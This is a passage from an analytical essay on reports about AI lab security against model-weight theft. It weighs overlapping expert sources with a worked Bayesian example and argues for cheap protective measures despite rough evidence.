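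It is harder to tell how far Gladstone's sources overlap with RAND's. Gladstone does not name its contacts at the labs, and RAND names only some of its experts, so the same people could have spoken to both. Nevo's 2025 essay also links to Gladstone's later report on superintelligence in its case for a national programme.

None of this is improper, but it changes how much a second report should add to a reader's confidence. Suppose a reader thinks lab security is equally likely to be weak or sound. Suppose also that a panel of experts would call it weak 80% of the time if it were weak and 40% of the time if it were sound, since security experts tend to worry. One panel's warning would raise the probability of weak security from 50% to 67%, a second independent warning would raise it to 80%, and five independent warnings would raise it to 97%.

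If the later reports consult the same panel, they will almost certainly get the same answer, and the probability stays at 67% however many reports appear. If there is an even chance that the second panel is the same as the first, the second warning raises the probability to about 72%. The overlap between the 2024 reports is unknown but unlikely to be zero.

Some later documents did add evidence, most usefully Anthropic's account of which attackers its security standard did not cover. Dean reports that anonymous polls at AI security workshops showed "strong consensus" on whether a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, which he takes as a sign that the labs are far from able to stop a state. However, he doesn't say how many people voted or whether any had advised RAND, and people who had read RAND's study would probably have answered similarly without knowing anything more.

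### The case for using rough evidence

Governments and companies often have to act before they have good evidence. RAND expected the work to take about five years. If officials waited for a proven theft, they would start that work only after the loss, and a company can't take back stolen weights. Nevo's proposal to prepare the tools without yet requiring anyone to use them is therefore sensible.

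A shared scale is useful even when its inputs are rough. Before RAND published its levels, a company could call its security "strong" and outsiders could not easily dispute it. Now *Closing the AI Security Gap* can point out that Anthropic limits outgoing data in its network, whereas SL4 requires the limit in hardware. These are different protections whether or not RAND's experts were right about the odds of bribery.

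The argument is stronger for cheap measures than for expensive ones. Cutting the number of people who can copy the weights makes sense across a wide range of estimates of how likely a theft is and how much harm it would do. Spending tens of billions of dollars on government data centres depends much more on those estimates. Researchers from Stanford and Princeton, quoted in VentureBeat's 2023 article, questioned the harm, writing that evidence of extra risk from models with openly available weights "remains quite limited". They were writing before models such as Mythos Preview, whose hacking abilities *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites as a reason for urgency. Their view may therefore be out of date, but the extra risk still has to be assessed for each model.

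A rough rating can also mislead when people treat it as a finding. An official who believes RAND found that the labs were at SL3 may spend money on stopping states, even if a lab is at SL2 and still needs protection from criminal gangs.
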